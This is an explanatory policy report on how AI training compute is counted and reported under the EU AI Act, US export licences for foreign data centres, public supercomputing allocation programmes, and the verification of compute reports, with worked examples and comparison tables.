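Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generated for training. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Generating a trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would add about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The provider doesn't count the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. On a literal reading, a company could therefore publish its own synthetic data before training and leave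 out the compute used to generate it.

Merging models takes very little computation, but the total includes the compute that trained the weights being combined. If the company averaged its model's weights with those of a separate model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to report 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, the European Commission instead excludes the compute that trained the larger model. The smaller model can therefore have a small total even if the larger one took ten times as much compute.

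The annex doesn't mention failed runs either. Suppose a fault stops the invented project on day 30 and the team restarts from a copy saved on day 29. The work up to day 29 counts, since the final model builds on it. It's unclear whether the lost day counts, because it updated parameters but those updates didn't survive. That day amounts to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the total, and would matter only if faults were frequent. A run the company abandoned entirely most resembles exploratory research, which the Commission excludes when only the lessons carry over to the final model. The Commission also excludes evaluations and red-team tests when their only purpose is to diagnose the model.

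These rules still appear to be in force. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but the threshold and exemptions it describes match the earlier text. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 didn't suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10²⁵ threshold, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

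### How post-training changes the project's legal position

Suppose the company adds reinforcement learning that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two more weeks on the same cluster at the same utilisation. The cumulative total rises to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is presumed to have systemic risk under the Act.

Until then, the company could keep the compute figure in its files unless the AI Office asked for it. The company must now send the figure to the Commission and meet the Act's additional duties for models with systemic risk.

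When the notice is due depends on when the company knew. If it had planned the reinforcement learning from the start, its first estimate should have included that compute, and the notice would have been due before the 60-day run began. If it made the decision on day 50, the company would have two weeks from that day. Doing the reinforcement learning after release wouldn't avoid the duty, because the European Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects monitoring throughout.

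The notice must state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method used to calculate it. For this project, the stated figure would be 1.0 × 10²⁵, exactly the threshold that the model has to exceed. Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The result changes if another company does the same post-training independently. Under the one-third rule, that company would become a provider only if it used more than 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it uses 2 × 10²⁴. The original developer's total remains 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission, even though the model received more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds.

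A company that modifies a model also needs to know how much compute was used to train the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the European Commission sets the limit for modifications at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. For the invented model before post-training, this substitute limit is about 85 times lower than the real limit of 2.8 × 10²⁴. A customer's modest fine-tuning can therefore become a regulated activity because the developer kept its compute secret.

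### What would a usable compute report contain?

A single total doesn't show most of the choices described above. The table gives a fuller report for the invented project, including its post-training. "Required" means the AI Act requires the field in the technical file, and "expected" means the Commission's non-binding guidelines call for it. The fields marked "inference" follow from the sources of error above and are not explicit requirements of the EU's rules on models.

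| Field | Entry for the invented project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Required; also expected in the notice |
| Method and approximations | Hardware method, compared with the token count | Expected |
| Assumptions and uncertainty | Utilisation measured weekly; total accurate to within 10% | Expected |
| Training time | 60 days, then 14 days of post-training | Required |
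| Energy, known or estimated | About 9 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling | Required |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Dense transformer, 200 billion | Required |
| Active parameters; tokens processed, with repeats | 200 billion; 7 trillion in the first run | Inference |
| Chip type, number, number format and peak rate | 4,096 H100s, 16-bit, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each | Inference |
| Location and operator | Address of the data centre; name of the cloud provider | Inference |
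| Chip-hours by stage | 5.9 million for the first run; 1.4 million for post-training | Inference |
| Utilisation and how the company measured it | 40%, excluding recomputation | Inference |
| Compute by stage | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then 2.0 × 10²⁴; no private synthetic data or merged weights | Inference |
| Compute left out, with reasons | Trial runs, evaluations and one abandoned run | Inference |
| Original model and its compute | None; the company trained from scratch | Inference |
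| Log behind each figure | Cluster job records, cloud invoices and training log | Inference |
| Version and reason for change | Second version, after the company added post-training | Inference |

Some of the inferred fields could appear in the description of the method, but a provider might reasonably keep that description to a short paragraph. The breakdown by stage would be the most useful addition, because it would show an official at once whether the company had included post-training and let the company correct one entry without recalculating the rest.

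Companies must already fill in the energy field, but their entries are hard to compare. The entry above assumes 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and a company that included cooling would report more for the same run. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal Commission document gave low priority to a common method for estimating energy consumption.

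Location and the underlying logs are the most sensitive entries. The logs could stay with the company if the report identified each one precisely and the company couldn't alter the logs afterwards. An auditor who doubted the 40% could then ask for the training log from a particular week instead of collecting all of the project's records.

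## What must data centres report under export licences for AI chips?

A data centre abroad that runs American AI chips sends few reports to the US government. Under the export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the companies that ship the chips file the routine reports. The data centre must know who its customers are and answer its suppliers' questions about them. It also needs a licence before it rents a large amount of capacity to companies from China and certain other countries.

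The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measure as an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until January 2027, so BIS may still revise the rule.

### When does a data centre need a licence?

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, so it covers a Chinese firm's Irish subsidiary that rents machines in Norway, but it appears not to cover capacity inside the United States.

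If a data centre takes on restricted customers at this scale after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips must get authorisation. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies that run data centres abroad get no exception.

BIS adds up the capacity at "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share work and run as a single pool, so operators can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer between sites. Digital links count as well as physical ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia from an operator that balances work between the two sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. The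 rule doesn't appear to add up capacity from unconnected providers, so the same company could rent 700 H100s from each of three separate firms and stay under the threshold.

It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers' capacity together. WilmerHale describes the count as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten describes a threshold for a single restricted company and advises operators to track capacity by customer group. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 400 H100s, would need a licence on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

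Smaller arrangements can need a licence under an older control on chips supplied "for" a restricted company. BIS now says that this control has always covered cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. Renting 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company stays below 12 million TPP but meets that test. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that BIS advises companies that have violated the older control to disclose it voluntarily. This could include companies that had read the control more narrowly.

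According to Holland & Knight, the new rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or supplies them. A French firm that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese carmaker could therefore trigger the licence requirement.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, so whether they can continue depends heavily on how fast BIS processes applications. BIS's guidance in June 2026 was more lenient. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that the guidance confirmed that licence requirements depended on where a recipient was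 headquartered, wherever it operated, but let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips "until further notice".

The legal basis for the deadline is weak in places. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the rule applies the deadline to a "significant volume" of compute but doesn't define the term, although 12 million TPP is the natural reading. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence for an existing service would lift. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. An operator whose application BIS rejected would have an argument to make in court.

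### What does 12 million TPP amount to?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its TPP, about 15,800, so 12 million TPP corresponds to 758 chips, close to TechCrunch's figure of 750.

By the hardware formula, 750 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would need about 390 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the chips would reach 10²⁵ in about 195 days, but their TPP would be the same.

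A cluster of this size is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size that Executive Order 14110 would have required companies to report. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let companies export more than twice this much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order. But the low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. A company would need at least 27 separate rentals, each just under the limit, to get the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, and it would have to make unconnected sites work together.

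None of the law firms' accounts mentions a minimum rental period. A data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a week would therefore need a licence, although the customer could perform only about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A customer that rented 700 H100s for fourteen months could reach 10²⁵ FLOP without the data centre needing a licence.

The licence requirement depends mainly on who receives the capacity, and only occasionally on how they use it. It applies to a Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s, whether for weather forecasts or a cyberattack model. A Japanese company with no restricted clients could rent 100,000 and train any model, and the rule wouldn't require anyone to report the model, its data or its total FLOP. BIS can ask about intended use when it reviews a licence application, but it receives applications only from those who need a licence.

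### Who files each report?

The law firms' accounts describe five kinds of document that pass between suppliers, data centres and BIS.

| Document | Who provides it | Who receives it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly shipment report | Exporter or other supplier relying on the exclusion for US-headquartered recipients | BIS | By the first business day of the following month | Parties and ultimate parents; destination and end users; product, TPP, quantity and date |
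| Recommender-system report | Supplier relying on that exclusion | BIS | To qualify for the exclusion | Customer, aggregate TPP and checks performed |
| Customer information | Data centre | Supplier, who must be able to show it to BIS | Before the supplier proceeds | The data centre's customer checks, including ownership and control |
| Notice about later use | Supplier | Data centre or other recipient | For shipments made without a licence | The need for BIS authorisation before any restricted use |
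| Licence application | Supplier for a restricted shipment; data centre for a restricted service | BIS | Before the shipment or change of use; existing services need the licence within 90 days | Details for case-by-case review |

A monthly report can replace a licence in only five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and only if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Other recipients in those countries need a licence whatever they use the chips for.

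Summaries of the rule differ on who must file the monthly reports. Katten's opening summary names the US-headquartered recipients, but its fuller explanation names the exporter, as do A&O Shearman and Greenberg Traurig. The exporter is also the more plausible filer because it has the details the form requires, such as product numbers and shipping dates.

Suppose an American server maker ships 2,000 H100s on 10 December 2026 to a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia. The server maker must report the shipment by 4 January, the first business day of the new year. BIS could work out from the quantity and the TPP per chip that the data centre had gained about 32 million TPP. If the cloud company rented 800 of the chips to a Chinese customer in March, it would need a licence, but the monthly reports would not show the rental because they cover only shipments. BIS might learn of the rental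 only if the company applied for the licence, a supplier asked about it before the next order or someone passed on a tip.

The recommender-system exclusion depends on the workload rather than the customer's nationality. Recommender systems rank or suggest products, videos or other content, for example in online shops and on social networks. A data centre can provide restricted companies with any amount of compute for this purpose without a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement and the compute is used for nothing else. A video platform that used the same rented cluster both to recommend and to generate clips would not qualify.

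This exclusion is hard to police because an accelerator can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. The report comes from a hardware supplier, which may not know what software its customer's customer is running. Katten also found a conflict within the rule. The operative text excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but the introduction says that data centres serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. BIS links to instructions for these filings on its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and warns there that the instructions may change.

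### What happens if a data centre won't answer?

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The November rule goes further by requiring a supplier to obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of its customers. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of this information, according to National Law Review (2026).

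If the data centre refuses to answer or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt with other evidence, get a licence or drop the sale. BIS would struggle to make a foreign company disclose its records, but this presumption puts the company's next delivery of chips at risk. The pressure is weaker on a data centre that already has all the chips it needs.

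An honest operator may also be unable to answer. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that many customers may share the same machines, work can move between sites and intermediaries may hide the final user. For example, a reseller might rent 1,000 H100s and divide them among 50 clients whose names the data centre never sees. The presumption would still apply, so the operator has a reason to make resellers disclose their clients before it signs a contract.

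The law firms disagree about how far the ownership checks extend. Jones Day treats a customer as restricted if it is located in a restricted country or if people or companies there own or control it. Most of the other firms mention only where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. They may differ because the licence requirement refers to headquarters, while the rule's note on customer checks also refers to ownership and control. If a Singapore start-up had no corporate parent but its controlling shareholder lived in Shanghai, the data centre would have to identify the shareholder in its checks. Whether it needed a licence to serve the start-up would depend on how BIS interprets "ultimate parent".

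Katten recommends that data centres track the TPP allocated to each customer group, ask customers to state their use (including any model training) and write audit and termination rights into their contracts. An operator that followed this advice would have much of the information needed for a compute report, but the records would stay in its own files unless a supplier or BIS asked for them.

### What do other chip approvals require?

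In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for exports to China itself. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but now considers them case by case if they meet certain conditions. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 21,000 limit applies to each chip, whereas the 12 million in the November rule applies to a customer's combined capacity.

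The January policy's conditions cover the supply of manufacturing capacity, the recipient's security procedures and independent testing in the United States. Testing can confirm a chip's performance before export, but only the condition on security procedures concerns what happens afterwards. It requires the exporter to show that the recipient has suitable procedures, which is different from reporting each month who used the chips.

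The United States took another approach with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, making large chip deals with both in May 2025. An overview published by Mondaq says the deals imposed strict security and reporting requirements on selected end users, but doesn't describe what those users must report. In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE more favourable treatment under its export rules. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) says named parties there can now receive certain advanced computing items without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as approval for specific entities, so other buyers in the country don't automatically benefit.

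Law firms describe the UAE's position under the November rule differently. Holland & Knight list a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman and Greenberg Traurig say that the July rule still governs the UAE. Their reading fits BIS's changes to its country lists. In July BIS moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries, and the November rule exempts that group from the general licence requirement, so BIS had to name the UAE separately to keep the July arrangement in place. A&O Shearman add that BIS will presume approval when a UAE transaction needs a licence.

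The November rule also ended a programme designed for data centres. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation to build "trusted ecosystems for the responsible use" of advanced chips. A validated end user is a recipient that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship approved goods to it without a separate licence each time. BIS could therefore examine a facility before its chips arrived. Under the November rule, a data centre without restricted customers may never deal with BIS, which saves work for both sides but leaves BIS with less information about the facility. The general programme for validated end users continues.

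### Malaysia

Malaysia is one of the five countries covered by the new licence requirement. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. On 1 December the minister said that officials did not know who was importing the chips.

The American reports may not fill that gap, because exporters send them to Washington and the law firms' accounts mention no duty to share them with Malaysia. Malaysia has a reason to collect its own figures. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licence applications. BIS has also said that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

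The American and Malaysian records would be most useful together. Suppose US licences and monthly reports showed 10,000 accelerators shipped to Malaysia in a quarter, while data centres there declared 8,000. The missing chips might be in a warehouse, in transit or already re-exported, and officials would know which importers to ask. If the data centres declared 12,000, some chips must have come by a route missing from the US records, such as resale through a third country. Power readings could show whether a site was running roughly the number it had declared. But none of these figures would identify the customers renting the machines, and the 12-million-TPP licence requirement depends on who those customers are.

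The inquiries into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips, raise a similar problem. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that the US government wanted to place Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The report is second-hand, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Shipping records alone couldn't settle such a case, because a lawful delivery to a cloud company in South-East Asia produces the same paperwork whether the machines later serve local businesses or restricted ones.

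US officials can investigate further through an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and serve the declared purpose. A cluster at the 12-million threshold would have about 95 servers with eight H100s each, which an inspector could count in an afternoon. To find out who had been using them, the inspector would also need the operator's contracts and access records. The law firms mention no schedule of visits in their accounts of the new rule. BIS doesn't appear to publish how many of its end-use checks take place at AI data centres, or how many staff it has for those checks.

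## How do publicly funded computing programmes monitor their users?

Researchers apply to a programme for free time on a public supercomputing centre's machines, and the centre's software records how much each project uses. The programme therefore doesn't have to rely on projects for usage figures. US export officials, by contrast, would have to request similar records from a private data centre.

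Officials know much less about what the computing time produced. They learn a project's purpose from the researchers' applications and reports, and the published terms require little information about the risks of the finished model.

### From application to award

Suppose a university team in Britain wants 400,000 GPU-hours to train a model on protein sequences. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of accelerator, running for an hour. The team would apply to the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose most powerful machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, so the request would occupy the whole machine for about three days.

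UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs the application process. Under its *AIRR compute opportunity*, a large project can apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. After an eligibility check, each applicant reviews up to five other proposals from the same call. Officials allocate computing time to the top tier of proposals first and choose partly by lottery when there is not enough. The criteria cover the project's ambition, its fit with government priorities, the team's previous use of GPUs and its plans for handling ethical issues.

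A team new to the machine can start with a smaller award through UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which offers 10,000 GPU-hours over three months after a light review. The call for mid-sized projects, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, treated a newcomer's first month as a trial. UKRI held back the rest of the award until the team had shown that its plan was feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. The trial limits how much GPU time a failing project can waste, but a team could still pass if it trained a different model from the one it had described.

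In the United States, the team would probably turn to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals of under three pages, each with at least two reviewers. A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and applicants hear the result within three months. Applicants must show how they calculated their request. In one example, 150 students each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours. The chosen machine charges 32 service units per hour, so the class asks for 96,000 units.

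### What does the operator measure?

Supercomputer users don't usually start their programs directly. They submit each job to a scheduler, software that manages the queue, and specify the number of nodes, the maximum running time and the project account to charge. A node is a single server, often with several accelerators. When enough nodes are free, the scheduler starts the job, records when it begins and ends, and deducts the cost from the project's balance:

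GPU-hours = nodes × GPUs per node × hours

If the protein team runs a job for 48 hours on 64 nodes with four GPUs each, the scheduler deducts 12,288 GPU-hours from the team's balance, about 3% of the award. The team can't under-report that job, because the same system that allocates the nodes also records their use. When the balance runs out, the operator can refuse new jobs or move them to the back of the queue.

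The scheduler counts how long a job occupies the hardware, not how many calculations it performs. A job that spends half its time waiting for data therefore counts the same as an efficient job of the same length. The team's 400,000 GPU-hours would come to about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation and half that at 20%.

An operator's logs, like a cloud company's billing records, cover only its own machines. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, researchers can combine a NAIRR award with one from ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NAIRR also offers commercial cloud time and access to AI companies' models, which the companies meter in dollars, credits or tokens. The NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance* says that a group within NAIRR coordinates usage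 reporting, but a project could still have used an unrelated cluster or rented machines privately.

### Progress reports and unused time

NAIRR projects normally have to finish within twelve months. The project leader writes two or three paragraphs after one month and again after six, then a three-page final report. These reports are short enough for a small team to write in an afternoon, but they give officials little evidence for checking what the project trained.

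ACCESS ties reporting more closely to the supply of compute. For small and medium projects, it initially releases no more than half of the available credits, which researchers exchange for time on particular machines. To get the rest, they must submit a progress report of up to three pages on what they have done, how they used the machines and what work remains. In the final report, they must also describe any significant departure from the original plan. Researchers who had changed a project for a bad reason would be unlikely to disclose the change.

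The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards much larger amounts of compute on two supercomputers at national laboratories, Frontier and Aurora. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) invites applications from universities, government laboratories and industry. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* gives an expected award size of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. A Frontier node has four accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 3.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 2 million node-hours at 40% utilisation would give about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions*, a project with a multiyear award must submit a renewal proposal to get time for its second and third years, and INCITE doesn't extend projects beyond their approved term.

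Operators watch closely for projects that use too little of their computing time. NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, takes time away from projects that fall behind the quarterly estimates in their proposals and returns it to a common pool. On 1 April 2024, only 27% of its projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their GPU award by the end of the year, and 7.3% had already used that much, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. By 1 October the shares were 39.7% and 23.9%. New projects have 60 days before any reduction, and a project that loses time can ask for more.

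Programmes can easily penalise under-use because they can verify it from usage logs. But because projects can lose unused compute time, researchers have a reason to run low-value jobs before a deadline. High usage is therefore weak evidence that a project needed its compute.

### How the terms compare

The table includes the EU's AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to EuroHPC's supercomputers.

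| Programme | Size of award | Reports | Permitted use | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot (US) | Depends on the request and the machine; normally up to 12 months | After one and six months, and at the end | AI research or teaching, with open results | Committee can adjust the requested amount; each operator sets its own terms |
| ACCESS (US) | Credits, with separate review for the largest projects | Before the second half of the credits, and at the end | Research or teaching; no proprietary work | Reduced future awards for large unused balances; unused time expires |
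| INCITE (US) | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Renewal proposal for each further year | Large-scale science and engineering | Renewal decision each year |
| EuroHPC AI Factories, industrial route | Fast Lane up to 50,000 GPU-hours; Large Scale above that | After completion | AI development and applications | Review before access; general conditions in EuroHPC's Access Policy |
| AIRR (UK), on Isambard-AI | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Information whenever the operator reasonably asks | The approved project only | Suspension or termination for breach |

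Review times vary widely. According to LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer centre in Finland, applicants to the Fast Lane get a decision within four working days. The smallest EuroHPC awards, for beginners, take two working days, and EuroHPC JU describes that review as a check of eligibility and technical fit. That is too short for a serious assessment of how a model might be misused. The number of projects also limits how closely each can be reviewed. Axner (2026) reports that EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since late 2021. Even a one-day safety review of each project would have taken one person roughly ten years.

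The UK terms give the operator the clearest right to investigate. Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, users may run only the project they described and must supply information about their "Material" when the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance. "Material" covers software, data and any results that users derive from them on the machine, so it appears to include a model's training data and weights. But the duty to supply information may not require users to hand over the weights for testing.

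The university can suspend access if it or UKRI thinks that a user is breaking the terms, and it then discusses the matter with the project's leader. It can close the account after a material breach or if the project poses a security risk to others. The suspension clause sets no deadline for fixing the problem and no test for restoring access. UKRI can also interrupt users to make room for urgent national work, so a paused project hasn't necessarily broken the terms.

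The same terms ban "any commercial use", although AIRR accepts companies and supports the early development of AI products. A company can presumably develop a prototype on Isambard-AI but not run a paid service there. The ban would be easier to apply if the terms distinguished product development from commercial use.

In the best-known case of misuse, NSF's inspector general reported in 2014 that a researcher had used about $150,000 worth of NSF-funded supercomputer time to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher lost access to NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended the researcher from receiving funds from any federal agency. Mining software is easy to recognise because it has no place in a scientific project, but an unauthorised AI model would be harder to spot on a machine where many users train models legitimately.

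After NSF issued new research-security guidance in July 2025, ACCESS began terminating accounts whose holders had ties to organisations on certain US government lists, including the export authority's Entity List. As with the November export rule, officials can enforce this restriction without knowing anything about the user's model.

### When is a compute award a grant?

The common rules for US federal grants, Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, give agencies stronger powers than most user agreements do. They clearly apply when an agency pays an organisation to run a computing programme. In September 2026, for example, NSF announced an operations centre to turn NAIRR from a pilot that had supported more than 800 research projects into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run the centre under a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement,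 which works like a grant but gives the agency a larger part in the work.

A researcher who receives machine time but no money from a programme usually accepts its conditions of use. Users of the National Research Platform, for instance, agree not to use it for financial gain and not to try to bypass its controls. ACCESS also separates compute from grants. Researchers without any funding can apply, and the leader of a compute project doesn't have to lead the grant that supports it.

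Such an allocation appears to be a user agreement rather than a grant. The boundary isn't completely clear, because Part 200 also treats some non-cash contributions as federal assistance, so the award document matters. If a university uses grant money to buy cloud time, Part 200 applies to that spending. A team with both a grant and a separate allocation for the same project has to satisfy two sets of conditions, and using the free hours for unrelated work could raise questions about the grant as well.

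The UK combines the two arrangements. The University of Bristol's terms normally require the project to have a UKRI grant award, and users promise not to put the university in breach of its own grant. The university's *Schedule 1* attaches UKRI's grant terms to the user contract, so even a team that receives no money must follow them.

Section 200.329 of Part 200, as revised in 2024, requires grant recipients to send performance reports at least once a year and normally no more than once a quarter. Recipients must compare their results with the award's objectives, explain any shortfall and promptly warn the agency of serious problems. The common format in NSF's *Research Performance Progress Reports* identifies the grant, the project and its main contributors, and records the contributors' effort in person-months. An agency that wanted to track GPU-hours would probably have to add a question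 about them.

Section 200.208 lets an agency impose extra conditions on a risky recipient, such as one that broke the terms of an earlier award. The agency might require more detailed reports, pay only after the recipient has incurred costs, or withhold permission for the next phase until it sees acceptable progress. The agency has to tell the recipient why it imposed a condition, what the recipient must do to have it removed, and how long the recipient has to do so.

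If such conditions can't fix the problem, the agency can use the stronger measures in section 200.339, eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*. It can withhold payments until the recipient takes corrective action, refuse to cover the costs involved, suspend or end the award, deny further funding, or begin proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards. Suppose a university team spent $100,000 of a medical research grant on cloud time for a commercial chatbot. The agency could disallow the cost, leaving the university to pay. It would first have to establish what the team ran, which the cloud invoice alone might not show.

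These financial penalties have little effect on a team that received only machine time. A programme can instead withhold the team's remaining hours, as ACCESS does until it receives a progress report. This works only while the team still needs compute, because a team that has finished training can leave with its model.

### What do programmes ask about the model?

NAIRR reviewers assess six things, according to Dahan and colleagues: the project's fit with the focus areas, its readiness, its technical feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience and the estimate of compute. The list doesn't include a safety evaluation of the model. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* includes AI safety among the research topics, so a team can receive computing time to study failures in other people's models without having to test its own. Applicants must declare some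 restrictions, such as export-controlled code or private health data, mainly so that NAIRR can assign their projects to a suitable machine.

UKRI requires applicants for large awards to explain how they will handle ethical issues and responsible research, and their answers count towards the decision. It says it also checks for compliance concerns when companies apply for the smaller Rapid Access awards. Bristol makes users responsible for following export controls, national security law and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act. But the published criteria don't require a test of the finished model or a separate review of dual-use research, meaning work that could help people do harm as well as good.

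Most of these programmes encourage or require openness because the public paid for the compute. NAIRR teams must make all their products public "to the extent possible", and users of Isambard-AI must make their results freely available. Neither rule mentions weights, but a trained model is an obvious product of an AI project. Openness lets other researchers check and reuse the work, but if a model has dangerous capabilities, the team can't limit access to it once others have downloaded the weights. NAIRR's qualification leaves room to hold back a dangerous model, but the team would first have to recognise the danger.

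The British protein team's 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP would be nearly six times the threshold for biological models in the revoked US executive order. A project running at 40% utilisation reaches that threshold after about 70,000 GPU-hours. UKRI lists engineering biology among its priority areas and knows how many GPU-hours each applicant wants, so it could add a check by sending the larger biology projects to a specialist, without collecting new compute figures. The specialist would still need to know about the training data and any existing model the team planned to build on, since fine-tuning a capable biological model could take far less than 70,000 GPU-hours.

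## How can a regulator check that a compute report is true?

On a public supercomputer, the operator's software measures what each project uses. A private developer normally supplies its own figures, so a regulator has to check that they are accurate for the runs reported and that no runs were left out.

A report's accuracy is easier to check than its completeness. Suppose the company in the earlier example reports 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 60 days of training on 4,096 H100s. An auditor can compare the job logs with the cloud invoices, look up the chip's peak rate and repeat the calculation. To check completeness, the auditor would also have to rule out a second model trained on machines the company didn't mention. An unreported run has no entry to inspect, so the auditor has to start from every chip the company could have used and establish what each one was doing.

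In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification of international agreements into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips into those sites and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. If every other check left doubts, inspectors could cut the power at a known site, but not at one they haven't found.

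### Accounting for every chip-day

At a known site, the main test of whether a report is complete is compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines this as verifying how much compute an operator used and checking that its declared uses account for a high fraction of the total, ideally all.

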